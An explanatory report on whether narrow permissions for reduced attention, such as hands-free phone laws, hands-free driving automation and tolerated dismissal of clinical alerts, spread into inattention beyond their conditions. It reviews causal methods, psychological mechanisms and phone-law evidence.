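# Do narrow permissions for reduced human attention spread beyond their conditions?

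## What a narrow permission is, and what would count as spread

A narrow permission is a rule, product design or tolerated practice that lets a person pay less attention under stated conditions. For instance, most US states forbid drivers to hold a phone during a call but allow hands-free calls. Some cars let the driver take both hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. Hospital software shows doctors so many trivial warnings that clicking past them has become ordinary practice. Each arrangement accepts some inattention in one part of a task, usually because full attention there seems to take more effort than it is worth.

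People may also become less attentive in parts of the task that the permission does not cover. Drivers who are allowed to let go of the wheel might also start looking away from the road, and doctors who dismiss trivial warnings might dismiss serious ones. If this happens often, anyone considering a permission has to take into account harm outside its conditions. Legislators face the same problem when they exempt some uses of AI from human review. Comparable permissions have existed for longer in road traffic and medicine, and researchers have measured some of their effects.

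### The three parts of a permission

A narrow permission specifies what attention may be relaxed, under what condition (the sanctioned condition), and what duty remains. Inattention counts as spread only if it goes beyond these limits.

Phone laws state all three explicitly. A hands-free law bans holding a phone while driving but allows hands-free use. In 2001, New York became the first state to ban hand-held calls for all drivers. Reagan's *Distracted driving*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that 32 states and the District of Columbia now ban both hand-held calls and texting, and that 21 of those states ban holding a device at all.

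*Hands Free Law*, from the Georgia Governor's Office of Highway Safety, reproduces a typical statute, the Hands-Free Georgia Act of 2018. A Georgia driver may not "physically hold or support" a phone with any part of the body, but may talk through an earpiece, headphones or a smartwatch, and may dictate a message that the phone turns into text. The law mainly permits reduced mental attention. Reagan explains that drivers in a phone conversation tend to keep their gaze near the centre of the road but may still fail to take in what they are looking at. The condition is that the phone stays out of the hand. The remaining duty is in subsection (b), which requires "due care" of every driver and forbids any distracting action, so it also applies to a driver on a legal call. The same is true in Britain, where Cumbria Police warn that officers can prosecute a distracted driver even when the phone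 is hands-free.

Whether an act breaks a rule depends on the rule's exact wording. In Pennsylvania, according to PennDOT's *Shapiro Administration Urges Drivers to Put the Phone Away*, the ban on hand-held devices applies even at a red light, and drivers who break it have faced a $50 fine since June 2026. Reagan notes that California's law did not specify whether it applied to a car that had stopped briefly. A researcher who sees a driver pick up a phone at a red light can therefore record a clear breach in Pennsylvania, but would have struggled to classify the same act in California.

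Partial automation builds the permission into the product. These systems, which the engineering body SAE International classes as Level 2, steer and control speed while the driver must keep watching the road. One example is Ford's BlueCruise, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined after two fatal crashes in 2024. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two modes. In the hands-required mode, the car shows a warning after 15 seconds without any force on the steering wheel. The hands-free mode permits drivers to take their hands off the wheel under two conditions. The car must be on a "Blue Zone" road, which is a limited-access highway with detailed mapping, and it must be going no faster than 80 mph. If the driver accelerates past that speed, the car switches back to the hands-required mode. The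 permission doesn't extend to the driver's eyes. Ford's manual says, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times."

The car enforces these parts unevenly. It ends hands-free mode automatically when the condition fails. It monitors the driver's eyes with a camera and a timer, and gives an alert after the driver looks away for five seconds continuously. The timer restarts whenever the camera detects a glance at the road, even one of 0.2 seconds, so a driver can look mostly elsewhere without triggering the alert.

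Clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians warnings, reminders or findings about a patient, has no such written terms. It might alert a clinician that two drugs interact or that a dose is too high. A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it without doing what it advises. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites a study in which primary care clinicians received more than 100 alerts a day. It adds that the vast majority of alerts from such systems are clinically inconsequential, so in most cases "clinicians should ignore them".

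No rule tells clinicians that they may give trivial alerts less attention. Software developers hesitate even to remove useless alerts, because they fear liability if a patient is harmed without a warning. The permission is tacit. Practice suggests that clinicians may read and weigh an alert less carefully if it is trivial, but must still act on serious alerts. This condition is harder to check than the one for a BlueCruise driver, who can see on the instrument panel which mode is running, because a clinician often cannot tell whether an alert is trivial without reading and weighing it.

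### Four kinds of spread, and deepening

Spread is a rise in inattention outside what the permission covers, caused by the permission. It is closely related to what social scientists call behavioral spillover. Galizzi and Whitmarsh (2019), in *How to Measure Behavioral Spillovers*, define this as the observable, causal effect of a change in one behavior on a different, later behavior. They also mention a looser usage that includes effects between domains, groups or places. Spread concerns only inattention, but the looser usage fits it better because inattention can spread to other people and can occur at the same time as the permitted behavior.

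A permission to reduce one kind of attention can spread to another. On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. Earlier in the trip the car had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and prompted the Ford driver to hold the wheel, and both times he complied within two seconds. But in the last five seconds before impact he looked repeatedly at the centre screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The NTSB traced his distraction to overreliance on the hands-free system. This fits a permission to take hands off the wheel spreading to eyes off the road, but it is a single case with no comparison group. He was also following directions to a charging station, and people stare at navigation screens even in cars without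 any automation.

Drivers can look at the road without paying attention. In a Swedish test-track experiment, Victor and Tivesten, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, report that 21 of 76 drivers crashed into an object while looking at it. These drivers had been supervising a reliable automated car and did not grasp that they had to act. Drivers can watch the road without having their hands on the wheel or understanding that they must act, so a study that records only gaze may miss part of any spread.

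Inattention can also spread to other situations or tools. The usual complaint about clinical alerts is that clinicians who have good reason to ignore meaningless warnings go on to ignore critical ones too (AHRQ PSNet). One possible cause is habituation, a weaker response to a repeated stimulus. Another is system-wide trust, where people treat several automated aids as one unit, so their experience with one determines how much they rely on the others.

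This report uses "carryover" for spread over time, when inattention persists after the condition that permitted it has ended. For example, a driver who has just switched off the automation and is steering by hand might still be slow to notice a hazard. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues) lists worse manual driving, delayed responses and more aggressive swerves as signs found in simulator studies. When the team began their own experiment, it was not known how far such findings extended to real roads. A late or clumsy swerve is not itself inattention, so it counts as carryover only if the driver was still paying less attention.

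Finally, the habit can pass to other people. AHRQ PSNet describes a teenager in hospital who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts". The physician picked up the habit from their advice, without needing months of useless warnings. The case also shows that the kinds of spread overlap, since the inattention had reached a serious situation as well as a new person.

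Deepening, unlike spread, is a rise over time in the permitted kind of inattention within the permitted condition. If a driver uses hands-free mode for a tenth of each motorway trip in the first month and for nearly all of it a year later, the inattention has deepened but stayed within the permission's limits. Deepening can still do harm, and a regulator who finds it should re-examine the permission's terms, whereas spread means that the permission does harm in situations its terms do not mention. Reports often fail to distinguish the two. AHRQ PSNet states that alert fatigue grows with exposure to alerts, but the finding does not separate trivial alerts from serious ones, so it may include both deepening and spread.

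### The comparison a causal claim needs

The hardest part of the definition to establish is "caused." If drivers look away more often in manual driving a year after they get a hands-free mode, they might have done so anyway. Showing spread requires an estimate of what the same people would have done without the permission. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers use a comparable group that did not get the permission.

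The standard calculation is the difference in differences. Let *Y* be the share of time a person is inattentive *outside* the sanctioned condition, *P* the group with the permission and *C* the comparison group:

$$\text{estimated spread} = (Y^{P}_{\text{after}} - Y^{P}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{C}_{\text{after}} - Y^{C}_{\text{before}})$$

An invented example shows how it works.

| Inattention outside the condition | Before | After | Change |
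|---|---|---|---|
| Group with the permission | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| Group without it | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Estimated spread | | | **+2 points** |

A study that followed only the permitted group would have reported 4 points, double the estimate. The estimate could also be negative, since drivers who don't have to steer might watch the road better. To measure spread, *Y* must be behavior outside the sanctioned condition. The same calculation for behavior inside it would show how far people use the permission, or how far it has deepened.

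The two groups need not start level. If the comparison group had gone from 13% to 15%, the estimate would still be 2 points, although a glance at the final figures alone (14% against 15%) would suggest that the permission makes people more careful. What the method does need is that both groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody received the permission. Econometricians call this parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, writes it as

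$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{2}(0) - Y_{1}(0) \mid D = 1] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{2}(0) - Y_{1}(0) \mid D = 0]$$

where 1 and 2 are the two periods, (0) marks the outcome without the permission, and *D* is 1 for the group that gets it and 0 for the other. The groups may differ, in other words, as long as the difference that comes from who ended up in which group is the same in both periods. Nobody can check the left-hand side in the second period, because by then the permitted group has the permission. Researchers have to argue for it.

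*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) includes two more assumptions, no anticipation and no spillover. Anticipation means that people change their behavior before the rule takes effect. Georgia's governor signed the hands-free law on 2 May 2018 and it took effect on 1 July, so a baseline from June might already include drivers who had bought a headset. No spillover means that the permission does not affect the comparison group, so the assumption fails if the behavior spreads to people in that group. Suppose that one point of the comparison group's two-point rise in the example above came from copying colleagues who had the permission. Without the permission, both groups would have risen by one point, so the true effect on the permitted group is 3 points, but the formula still returns 2. Where habits pass easily between people, as on a hospital ward, researchers do better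 to compare separate wards or hospitals than colleagues who work side by side.

Random assignment makes it much easier to argue that the groups are comparable, and Galizzi and Whitmarsh prefer it. With enough people in each group, a researcher can simply compare the groups' later behavior. Galizzi and Whitmarsh also suggest calculating an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the untargeted behavior divided by the percentage change in the targeted one. If a permission doubled inattention where it applied, and inattention elsewhere was 14% when it would otherwise have been 12%, the elasticity would be about 0.17. They recommend following people for weeks or months after an intervention ends, and for more than three to six months to detect a new habit. Few spillover studies do any follow-up, which is a serious gap for studying carryover.

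"Without the permission" also needs a definition, as phone laws show. Before a state passes a hands-free law, drivers may often make both handheld and hands-free calls. The law bans only the handheld calls, so a comparison with a state that has no such law measures the effect of the ban. Measuring the effect of leaving hands-free calls legal would require a comparison with a total ban. Reagan counts 33 states and the District of Columbia that forbid teenage drivers all use of electronic devices, including hands-free use. But these bans cover only young drivers, and little is known about their effects in their current form.

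### Rival explanations

Several other processes can produce the same pattern as spread, and a comparison group rules out some of them only if researchers choose it well.

Growing familiarity with the equipment is the most ordinary alternative explanation for a drop in attention. People watch a new car closely in the first weeks and later relax, whatever the manual permits. Drivers of the same new model without the hands-free mode would also go through this change, so they are a better comparison group than drivers of older cars, who would not.

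People who know they are in a study often make more of an effort at first, which psychologists call a Hawthorne effect. As they forget the camera in the car, their inattention rises back to its usual level, which would look like growth in a before-and-after study. The problem largely cancels out if both groups carry the same camera for the same length of time. Galizzi and Whitmarsh also warn that people who realise they are in the comparison group may try harder to make up for it, which would make spread look larger than it is.

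Self-selection concerns who takes up a permission. Hands-free BlueCruise needs a subscription, and the people who pay for it may already have been inclined to look at their phones. Risky habits tend to cluster. Reagan describes a study that monitored drivers for a year and found that those who spent the most driving time on their phones also had the most crashes and near crashes. Reagan also describes a 2026 analysis in which drivers who sped were more likely to use their phones. Difference in differences removes a constant gap between groups, but it does not help if the people who chose the permission were already becoming less attentive.

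Lost skill is harder to deal with, because the permission itself may cause it. A driver who has let the car steer for months may steer badly even while paying full attention. The resulting late or jerky swerve looks the same as inattention in a crash report or a reaction time, and no comparison group can remove the effect. Separating the two requires a more direct measure of attention, such as where the driver was looking and when they first noticed the hazard.

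By contrast, the comparison group is meant to account for a general trend. Many early studies of phone laws date from before smartphones were widespread, and Reagan argues that the newer devices have fundamentally changed how drivers get distracted. Drivers in a state that passed a hands-free law in those years would probably have become more distracted even without the law. The comparison holds as long as smartphones reached both groups at about the same pace.

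### Permission or reliable automation?

In most studies of automation, even a well-matched comparison can't separate the effect of a permission from the effect of a machine that works well. Permission to let go of the wheel comes with a car that steers well, and people tend to relax when a machine works well, whether or not anyone has told them they may. A study that compares drivers in a hands-free car with drivers in an ordinary car therefore measures both effects at once. Comparing the two BlueCruise modes on the road would not solve this, because hands-free mode works only on mapped highways and the other mode works on any road with suitable lanes, so road type would differ along with the permission.

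One way to isolate the effect of a permission is to keep the automation the same and change only the permission. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, using a desktop driving simulator. They randomly assigned university students to conditions that included automation with hands off the wheel (13 people), the same automation with a hand on the wheel (13), and no automation (12). Everyone also did a memory task on a laptop to one side. The eye tracker classed drivers as visually distracted 76% of the time with hands off, 74% with a hand on, and 53% without automation. Distraction was therefore 21 points higher with automation and a hand on the wheel than without automation. Letting go of the wheel added 2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. On this measure, there was hardly any spread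 from hands to eyes.

In the same experiment, though, hands-off drivers responded to hazards less often. Twice in each drive, an obstacle appeared that the automation would not avoid. Drivers with their hands off the wheel failed to respond in 12 of 26 cases, compared with 4 of 26 for drivers with a hand on it. The whole difference came from the first obstacle, when 10 hands-off drivers and 2 hand-on drivers failed to respond. At the second, 2 drivers in each group failed. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that touching the wheel may remind people of their responsibility to drive. They also acknowledge that some participants may have been unsure what responses the simulation allowed. Each drive lasted under three minutes.

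A longer test in a real car found no such benefit. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 76 test-track drivers from the Swedish experiment above, who spent 30 minutes with highly reliable automation before the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary object. The main comparison was between 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel and 30 who did not. The median driver began to steer 1.31 seconds before reaching the object with the requirement and 1.58 seconds before without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust mattered more, as all 21 drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had highly trusted the automation to handle the situation, although the crash may have coloured their ratings.

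The test-track experiment deserves more weight than the simulator experiment because it used a real car, a longer drive and larger groups. It suggests that drivers' trust in the automation mattered more than whether they were allowed to let go of the wheel. Both experiments ended at the hazards and did not follow drivers into manual driving afterwards, so neither can show whether any carryover comes from the permission or from the automation itself.

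## Why inattention might carry over, and what might contain it

Whether a permission spreads should depend on why people relax. One driver may have stopped noticing a chime, another may trust the car, and a third may reach for the phone at every slowdown without thinking about it. Each would need something different to become attentive again. Psychologists and sociologists have described several such processes. Most of them should make inattention spread, though to different places, while two give reasons to expect that it will mostly stay within the permission's limits.

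### Signals that look alike

Generalization of habituation occurs when people's weaker response to a repeated stimulus extends to a new one that resembles it. This has many chances to happen on computers, because software companies design their messages to look consistent. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of 40,191 Android users, who received an average of 26 notifications a day. The paper reports an online experiment that tested whether dismissing such messages makes people careless about a security warning they have never seen before.

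The team recruited 600 people in the United States to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a security warning in place of the first score box, while the other half saw it in place of the fifteenth, after dismissing 14 boxes. The task ended after this single warning.

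The warning also varied. Two imitation browser messages looked much like the score box: a request for the user's location and a request to install an add-on. Two looked quite different: a prompt to save a program file and a prompt to open a spreadsheet with macros (small programs that can carry malicious code). About 60 people saw each message at each position. The percentages below are calculated from the odds in the paper.

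| Message | Looks like the score box? | Clicked through, no boxes before | Clicked through, after 14 boxes | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | Yes | 25% | 46% | 2.60 (1.20–5.62) |
| Add-on request | Yes | 25% | 39% | 1.95 (0.89–4.24) |
| Save program file | No | 3% | 3% | 1.00 (0.14–7.34) |
| Open macros | No | 13% | 8% | 0.59 (0.18–1.92) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people were more likely to click through after the score boxes. The evidence is strongest for the location request. The add-on result passes the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction. The save prompt result is inconclusive because almost nobody clicked through at either position, and its interval is too wide to rule out a large effect.

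Tired or hurried people would also click faster, so to rule out fatigue, the team showed another 120 participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, half of them at each position. Fatigue should make people respond faster to anything that appears late in the task, whereas generalization should make them respond faster only to things that look like the score box. People did not respond significantly faster to the duck at position 15. Across the four warnings, however, they moved the mouse about 37% faster after the 14 boxes, and the fitted model implies that they answered the location request about 1.1 seconds sooner.

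These participants also answered the save prompt about half a second sooner. Vance and colleagues treat this as no change, but their figures (p = 0.021) suggest that the prompt's different appearance may have weakened the effect without removing it. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. Knowing where to click would help most with a message laid out like the score box, so it could explain part of the pattern. Even so, the study comes close to demonstrating spread directly, because it had a randomly assigned comparison group, people had good reason to dismiss the score boxes, and they were then more careless with a message that mattered.

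A later journal paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and one brain-imaging (fMRI) experiment on habituation to ordinary notifications that transfers to security warnings. It concludes that designers can reduce the transfer by making warnings differ from notifications in either appearance or mode of interaction. It also argues that the process is unconscious, so it may affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification. If that is right, explaining a permission's limits will not be enough to keep people attentive outside those limits.

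In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues explain why both remedies should work. People who see many notifications form a mental model of how they look, and the brain relies on that model when something similar appears. A warning with a distinctive look does not match the model, so it attracts attention. People also learn a routine for dismissing messages, usually a single click. If a warning has a slider instead of a button, the routine fails and they have to work out what to do.

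Habituation also fades with rest. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tracked brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to repeated warnings partly recovered between days but still declined over the week. In the paper's three-week field experiment, phone users heeded fewer app-installation permission warnings over time, but the decline was much slower for users whose warnings kept changing in appearance. If habituation alone caused carryover, a break from the signals should shorten it. However, people also become more efficient at processing familiar images, and Vance and colleagues note that this perceptual learning can last much longer.

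Generalization of habituation requires a repeated signal. It could explain why a clinician overlooks a serious alert that resembles many trivial ones. It is a much weaker explanation for why a driver stops watching an open road, because no signal there has lost its effect.

### Several aids treated as one

The Swedish test-track experiment suggested that a person's trust in a machine can affect their attention even when the machine gives no signal. People with system-wide trust would extend that attitude from one automated aid to the others in the system, whereas people with component-specific trust would judge each aid on its own record.

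Most laboratory tests have used simulated aircraft gauges. Each gauge has an automated aid that recommends whether to treat it as faulty, and the participant decides whether to agree. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges while following a moving target, as if flying a drone. The two aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to combine their experience with both into a single estimate of reliability.

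With only two gauges, the worse aid makes up half of the system, so later experiments added more gauges. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Giving people information and feedback about the aids improved their overall performance, but they still largely treated the aids as a unit. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used up to eight gauges. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven never erred, yet the faulty aid still lowered people's dependence on the perfect ones. False alarms had a larger effect than missed faults, reducing both compliance (acting when an aid reports a fault) and reliance (leaving a gauge alone when its aid is silent).

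The effect also appears when people only imagine a failure. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 people online to picture a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake also gave lower trust ratings to unrelated devices, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. Imagining a faulty fuel light in a rental car had a similar effect among 120 others. These ratings of imagined events are weaker evidence than the gauge experiments, which recorded what people did.

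All of this is distrust spreading, and distrust tends to make people check more. A permission would do harm through the opposite process, in which good experience with one aid leads people to check a worse one too little. If people really do pool their experience, this should happen as well. Suppose they simply averaged the eight aids in the experiment by Tunstall and colleagues:

$$\frac{0.70 + 7 \times 1.00}{8} \approx 0.96$$

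With equal weighting, people would underrate each perfect aid by about 4 percentage points and overrate the faulty one by about 26. The overrating grows as the number of good aids increases. But equal weighting is probably unrealistic, because people notice failures more readily than smooth operation.

Researchers have studied the spread of distrust more than the spread of trust. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of how people's attitudes toward one AI system carry over to others, and both looked at bad experiences. In one, a poorly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In the other, harmful behavior by one AI lowered people's opinion of AI systems in general more than similar behavior by a person lowered their opinion of people.

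An experiment with a simulated smart home offers some indirect evidence on high trust. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) had 82 students set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of the students heard the same voice in every room, and the other half heard a different voice in each. The assistants worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, reliability fell to 60% in the living room and stayed at 100% in the other rooms.

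| Average trust (0–100) | Living room, before → after | Other rooms, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 → 21 | about 46 → 65 |
| Four voices | 45 → 24 | about 45 → 42 |

Trust in the assistant in the living room fell at least as far with one voice across all four rooms as with four voices. The single voice's good record in the other three rooms did not protect its reputation there, which suggests that high trust does not spread easily. But the assistant announced each failure aloud, so nobody had to discover it. High trust might still spread where errors are hard to see, and it would do the most damage there.

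When all the rooms shared one voice, trust in the three perfect rooms rose after the living room became unreliable, the opposite of what the gauge experiments found. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, because one room's failures changed opinions of the others. They also mention a simpler explanation, that participants were gradually learning how good those rooms were. The number of voices had no reliable effect on how often people used the assistants. Both groups delegated less in the living room and did not noticeably cut back elsewhere. People can therefore report a change in trust without becoming less selective about where they delegate.

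People seem to need more than a visible difference to judge each part of a system separately. In one earlier experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, participants worked with four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and still pooled their trust. With security warnings, by contrast, a change of appearance did help. Time spent with the system may matter more. Lopez and colleagues know of only three studies that lasted several days, and these are among the few in which people judged each part separately. They include experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators lost trust in the one faulty subsystem but kept it in the others. Lopez and colleagues also suspect that time pressure and difficult side tasks encourage pooling, because a busy person has little choice but to rely on everything.

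### Actions that cues set off

A habit is an action that a person has repeated so often in the same setting that a familiar cue sets it off with little thought. In an appendix, Vance and colleagues distinguish habit from habituation. Habituation weakens a response, whereas habit makes a particular action more automatic.

In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues showed that habits depend closely on their setting. They gave cinemagoers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as the fresh, although they disliked it. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn than the fresh. They also ate less of the stale popcorn in the cinema when they had to use their non-dominant hand.

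This suggests that permitted inattention will recur whenever its cues appear, even where the permission doesn't apply. Suppose that a driver gets used to checking the phone whenever traffic slows while the automation is on. Traffic also slows during manual driving, and the driver may reach for the phone then too, even if they know the rule and agree with it. The habit could also outlast the permission by months, since withdrawing the permission doesn't remove the cue.

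The popcorn experiment suggests two ways to contain a habit. One is to give the permitted condition its own cues, such as a special display or a different seating position. The habit may then become tied to those cues and not occur elsewhere. The other is to interrupt the action, as eating with the non-dominant hand did. However, habits take many repetitions to form, so a simulator drive of a few minutes cannot confirm or refute this account.

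### What a group comes to accept

Individuals form habits, and groups can also drift from their standards. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this drift the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier shuttle flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but each of those flights returned safely. Engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it an acceptable risk and flew again. They came to see the damage as normal, so somewhat worse damage then seemed only a small step further.

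Most of the people Vaughan describes followed the official procedures and did not think they were breaking rules, but their shared idea of an acceptable risk shifted. Outsiders could see the departure from earlier standards more easily than insiders, who had watched it grow in small steps.

A narrow permission could start the same process. Suppose a team that is allowed to skip checks on simple cases skips one on a slightly harder case, and nothing goes wrong. After a while, the team counts the harder case as simple. New colleagues learn the current practice and never see the original limit, much as the doctor in the overdose case picked up a habit from colleagues. This account predicts that the practice will spread to new people and that the permission will gradually seem to cover more cases. Independent reviewers should be able to stop this by comparing practice with the original limit,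 provided that it was written down.

Vaughan's evidence is a detailed history of one organisation, chosen because it ended in disaster. It makes the process credible but doesn't show how common it is. Many groups presumably tolerate a small departure for years and go no further, but such cases are rarely written about.

### Why inattention might stay within its limits

People with a narrow permission might overextend it at first and then learn where it ends. This would resemble discrimination learning, a well-known pattern in psychology. An animal that gets food after one tone will at first generalize, responding to similar tones as well. If those tones never bring food, it gradually stops responding to them.

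The driving-simulator experiment by Cabrall and colleagues fits this account, since the hands-off drivers' disadvantage had disappeared by the second obstacle. They may have learned from a single surprise that the automation would not always react.

Discrimination learning depends on consequences that differ between conditions and that people notice. In the simulator, everyone met an obstacle within minutes. On a real road, a driver can look away hundreds of times in manual driving before anything goes wrong, and each uneventful glance makes looking away seem safer. The account therefore predicts good containment where mistakes bring quick, visible feedback, and little where errors are rare or come to light much later. Even with good feedback, participants in the four-gauge experiment mostly trusted the gauges as a group rather than judging each one separately.

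Risk compensation, the idea that people adjust their care to the danger they perceive, predicts that inattention will stay within the permission even without any such training. The economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) made the idea famous by arguing that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which cancelled out the expected saving of lives. Many later researchers found a smaller offset. If the idea holds here, a driver who relaxes because the car seems to be driving safely should become alert again on taking over, because the danger now feels greater. People might even become more careful outside the permission.

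Risk compensation limits spread only if people perceive the risk correctly. Drivers on a hands-free call cannot easily tell how much of the road they are missing, and some may conclude from the law that such calls are safe. If a permission makes people underestimate the danger outside its conditions, risk compensation would lead them to pay less attention there too. System-wide trust could have the same effect by making a poor aid seem safer than it is.

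### Telling the accounts apart

Several of these processes can operate at once, and a count of missed hazards would be consistent with most of them. They differ more in where inattention should appear, how long it should last and what should end it. For example, if inattention disappears after a few days without alerts, that suggests habituation more than habit. If it is worst among newcomers who have never used the permission, individual learning cannot fully explain it.

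| Mechanism | Spread it predicts | What should stop it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization of habituation | To new signals that look or work like the familiar ones; carryover that fades with rest | A distinct appearance or mode of interaction; a break from the signals | Responses fall equally for similar and dissimilar signals |
| System-wide trust | From a reliable aid to a less reliable one that seems part of the same system | Long experience with each aid; aids that people perceive as separate agents | People check a poor aid just as much when good aids surround it |
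| Cue-driven habit | To any situation that shares the cue; carryover that may last for months | Cues found only in the sanctioned condition; an obstacle to the habitual action | Inattention ends as soon as the permission does, although the cues remain |
| Normalization of deviance | To other people, and to steadily more serious cases | A written limit and independent reviewers who compare practice with it | Breaches stay level for years, and newcomers keep to the original limit |
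| Learning to tell situations apart | Some at first, then less | It limits spread by itself, if feedback is quick and visible | Spread persists or grows despite clear feedback |
| Risk compensation | None if people judge the risk correctly; otherwise, wherever they underestimate it | Accurate information about danger outside the permission | People recognise the higher risk but take no more care |

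## Phone laws that ban holding a phone but allow hands-free calls

In 2003, officials at NHTSA, the US road safety agency, drafted a letter for Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta to send to the country's governors. They wanted to warn states against banning handheld calls while leaving hands-free calls legal. Research had found little or no difference between the two kinds of call in how much they distract drivers, the officials argued, so such a law would not address the problem. It might also "erroneously imply that hands-free phones are safe to use while driving". Mineta neither signed nor sent the letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What might the hands-free law accomplish?*

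Many states passed such laws anyway. Researchers have since measured how drivers responded, although few of their studies were designed to detect spread.

### What these laws can test

Hands-free laws restrict phone use that was previously legal, so studies of them measure the effect of the ban and test the effect of the permission only indirectly. Phone use might fall after a law passes and still be higher than it would have been under a total ban.

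Spread could mean that drivers do more of what the law forbids, such as typing or scrolling. It could also start with drivers believing that any hands-free task is safe, because some of these tasks are much more demanding than a call. Psychologists at the University of Utah rated distraction on a scale from 1 to 5, where listening to the radio scored 1.2. The university's *Up to 27 seconds of inattention after talking to your car* (2015) reports that hands-free calls scored 2.3, barely less than handheld calls at 2.5. Using Apple's Siri for tasks that included sending texts scored 3.7. Georgia's law permits dictated messages but still requires due care, so a driver whose voice task is too demanding to allow careful driving has gone beyond the permission.

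Bans on all phone use by teenagers come closest to the missing comparison between total bans and bans that allow hands-free calls. *Driver Cellphone and Texting Bans in the United States*, a 2014 review by McCartt, Kidd and Teoh, describes two studies of such a ban in North Carolina, in which observers found no change in teenagers' phone use, either soon after the law or later. The total ban therefore did no better than the partial bans on adults, which is mild evidence that leaving hands-free calls legal does not do much harm. But police issued few citations to teenagers, and a law that applies to only one age group is hard to enforce.

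### From handheld to hands-free calls

Drivers seem to switch to hands-free calls when a state bans handheld ones. Benedetti, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Talking on handsfree and handheld cellphones while driving*, analysed 16,067 responses to a national survey from 2012 to 2017. After statistical adjustment, drivers in states with a handheld ban were 38% less likely to report handheld calls and 10% more likely to report hands-free calls. They were also 13% less likely to report calls of any kind.

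These percentages have different bases, so they cannot be added. Suppose that in a state without a ban, 50 drivers in 100 make handheld calls and 50 make hands-free calls, with many doing both. By the survey's ratios, 31 would make handheld calls and 55 would make hands-free calls in a state with a ban. That is 19 fewer handheld callers but only five more hands-free callers. The rest of those who gave up handheld calls either made hands-free calls already or no longer call at all.

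A driver who moves a conversation from a handset to the car's speakers has replaced a banned behavior with a permitted one. The conversation may be just as distracting as before, as NHTSA officials objected, but the law allows it. An increase in hands-free calls within one state would count as deepening. It would be evidence of spread only if those calls led drivers to do something the law forbids, such as making handheld calls. Handheld calls became less common.

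The survey compared different states, and those that passed bans may already have had more cautious drivers. The evidence that handheld calls fell is stronger. McCartt and colleagues describe a study in which observers counted drivers holding phones in New York, Connecticut and the District of Columbia, before and after each ban, and in comparison areas without one. Up to seven years later, handheld calling was 24–76% lower than expected without the bans. Drivers had little chance of getting a ticket, so the laws seem to have changed habits without much enforcement.

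The rise in hands-free calls is harder to verify. Drivers in a state with a ban have a reason to deny making handheld calls or to describe them as hands-free, and either would exaggerate the shift to hands-free calls. Roadside observers cannot reliably count hands-free calls either. According to IIHS's *Bans reduce phone use, but what about crashes?* (2014), observers in federal surveys record a hands-free call only if they can see an earpiece or headset, so they miss drivers who talk through the car's own speakers. Reagan reports that the government estimates 5.8% of US drivers were on a call of either kind at any given moment of the day in 2024. Observers saw only 1.9% talking on a handheld phone, and the estimate for hands-free calls relies on drivers' own reports.

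The survey also counted callers rather than minutes of talking. If a law makes hands-free calls seem safe, the remaining callers might talk longer, and the 13% reduction would overstate the benefit. A permitted alternative also doesn't always replace the banned one. *Comparing handheld and hands-free cell phone usage behaviors while driving*, which used recordings of everyday driving, found that people with hands-free equipment still used the handheld phone for a notable share of their calls and other phone tasks.

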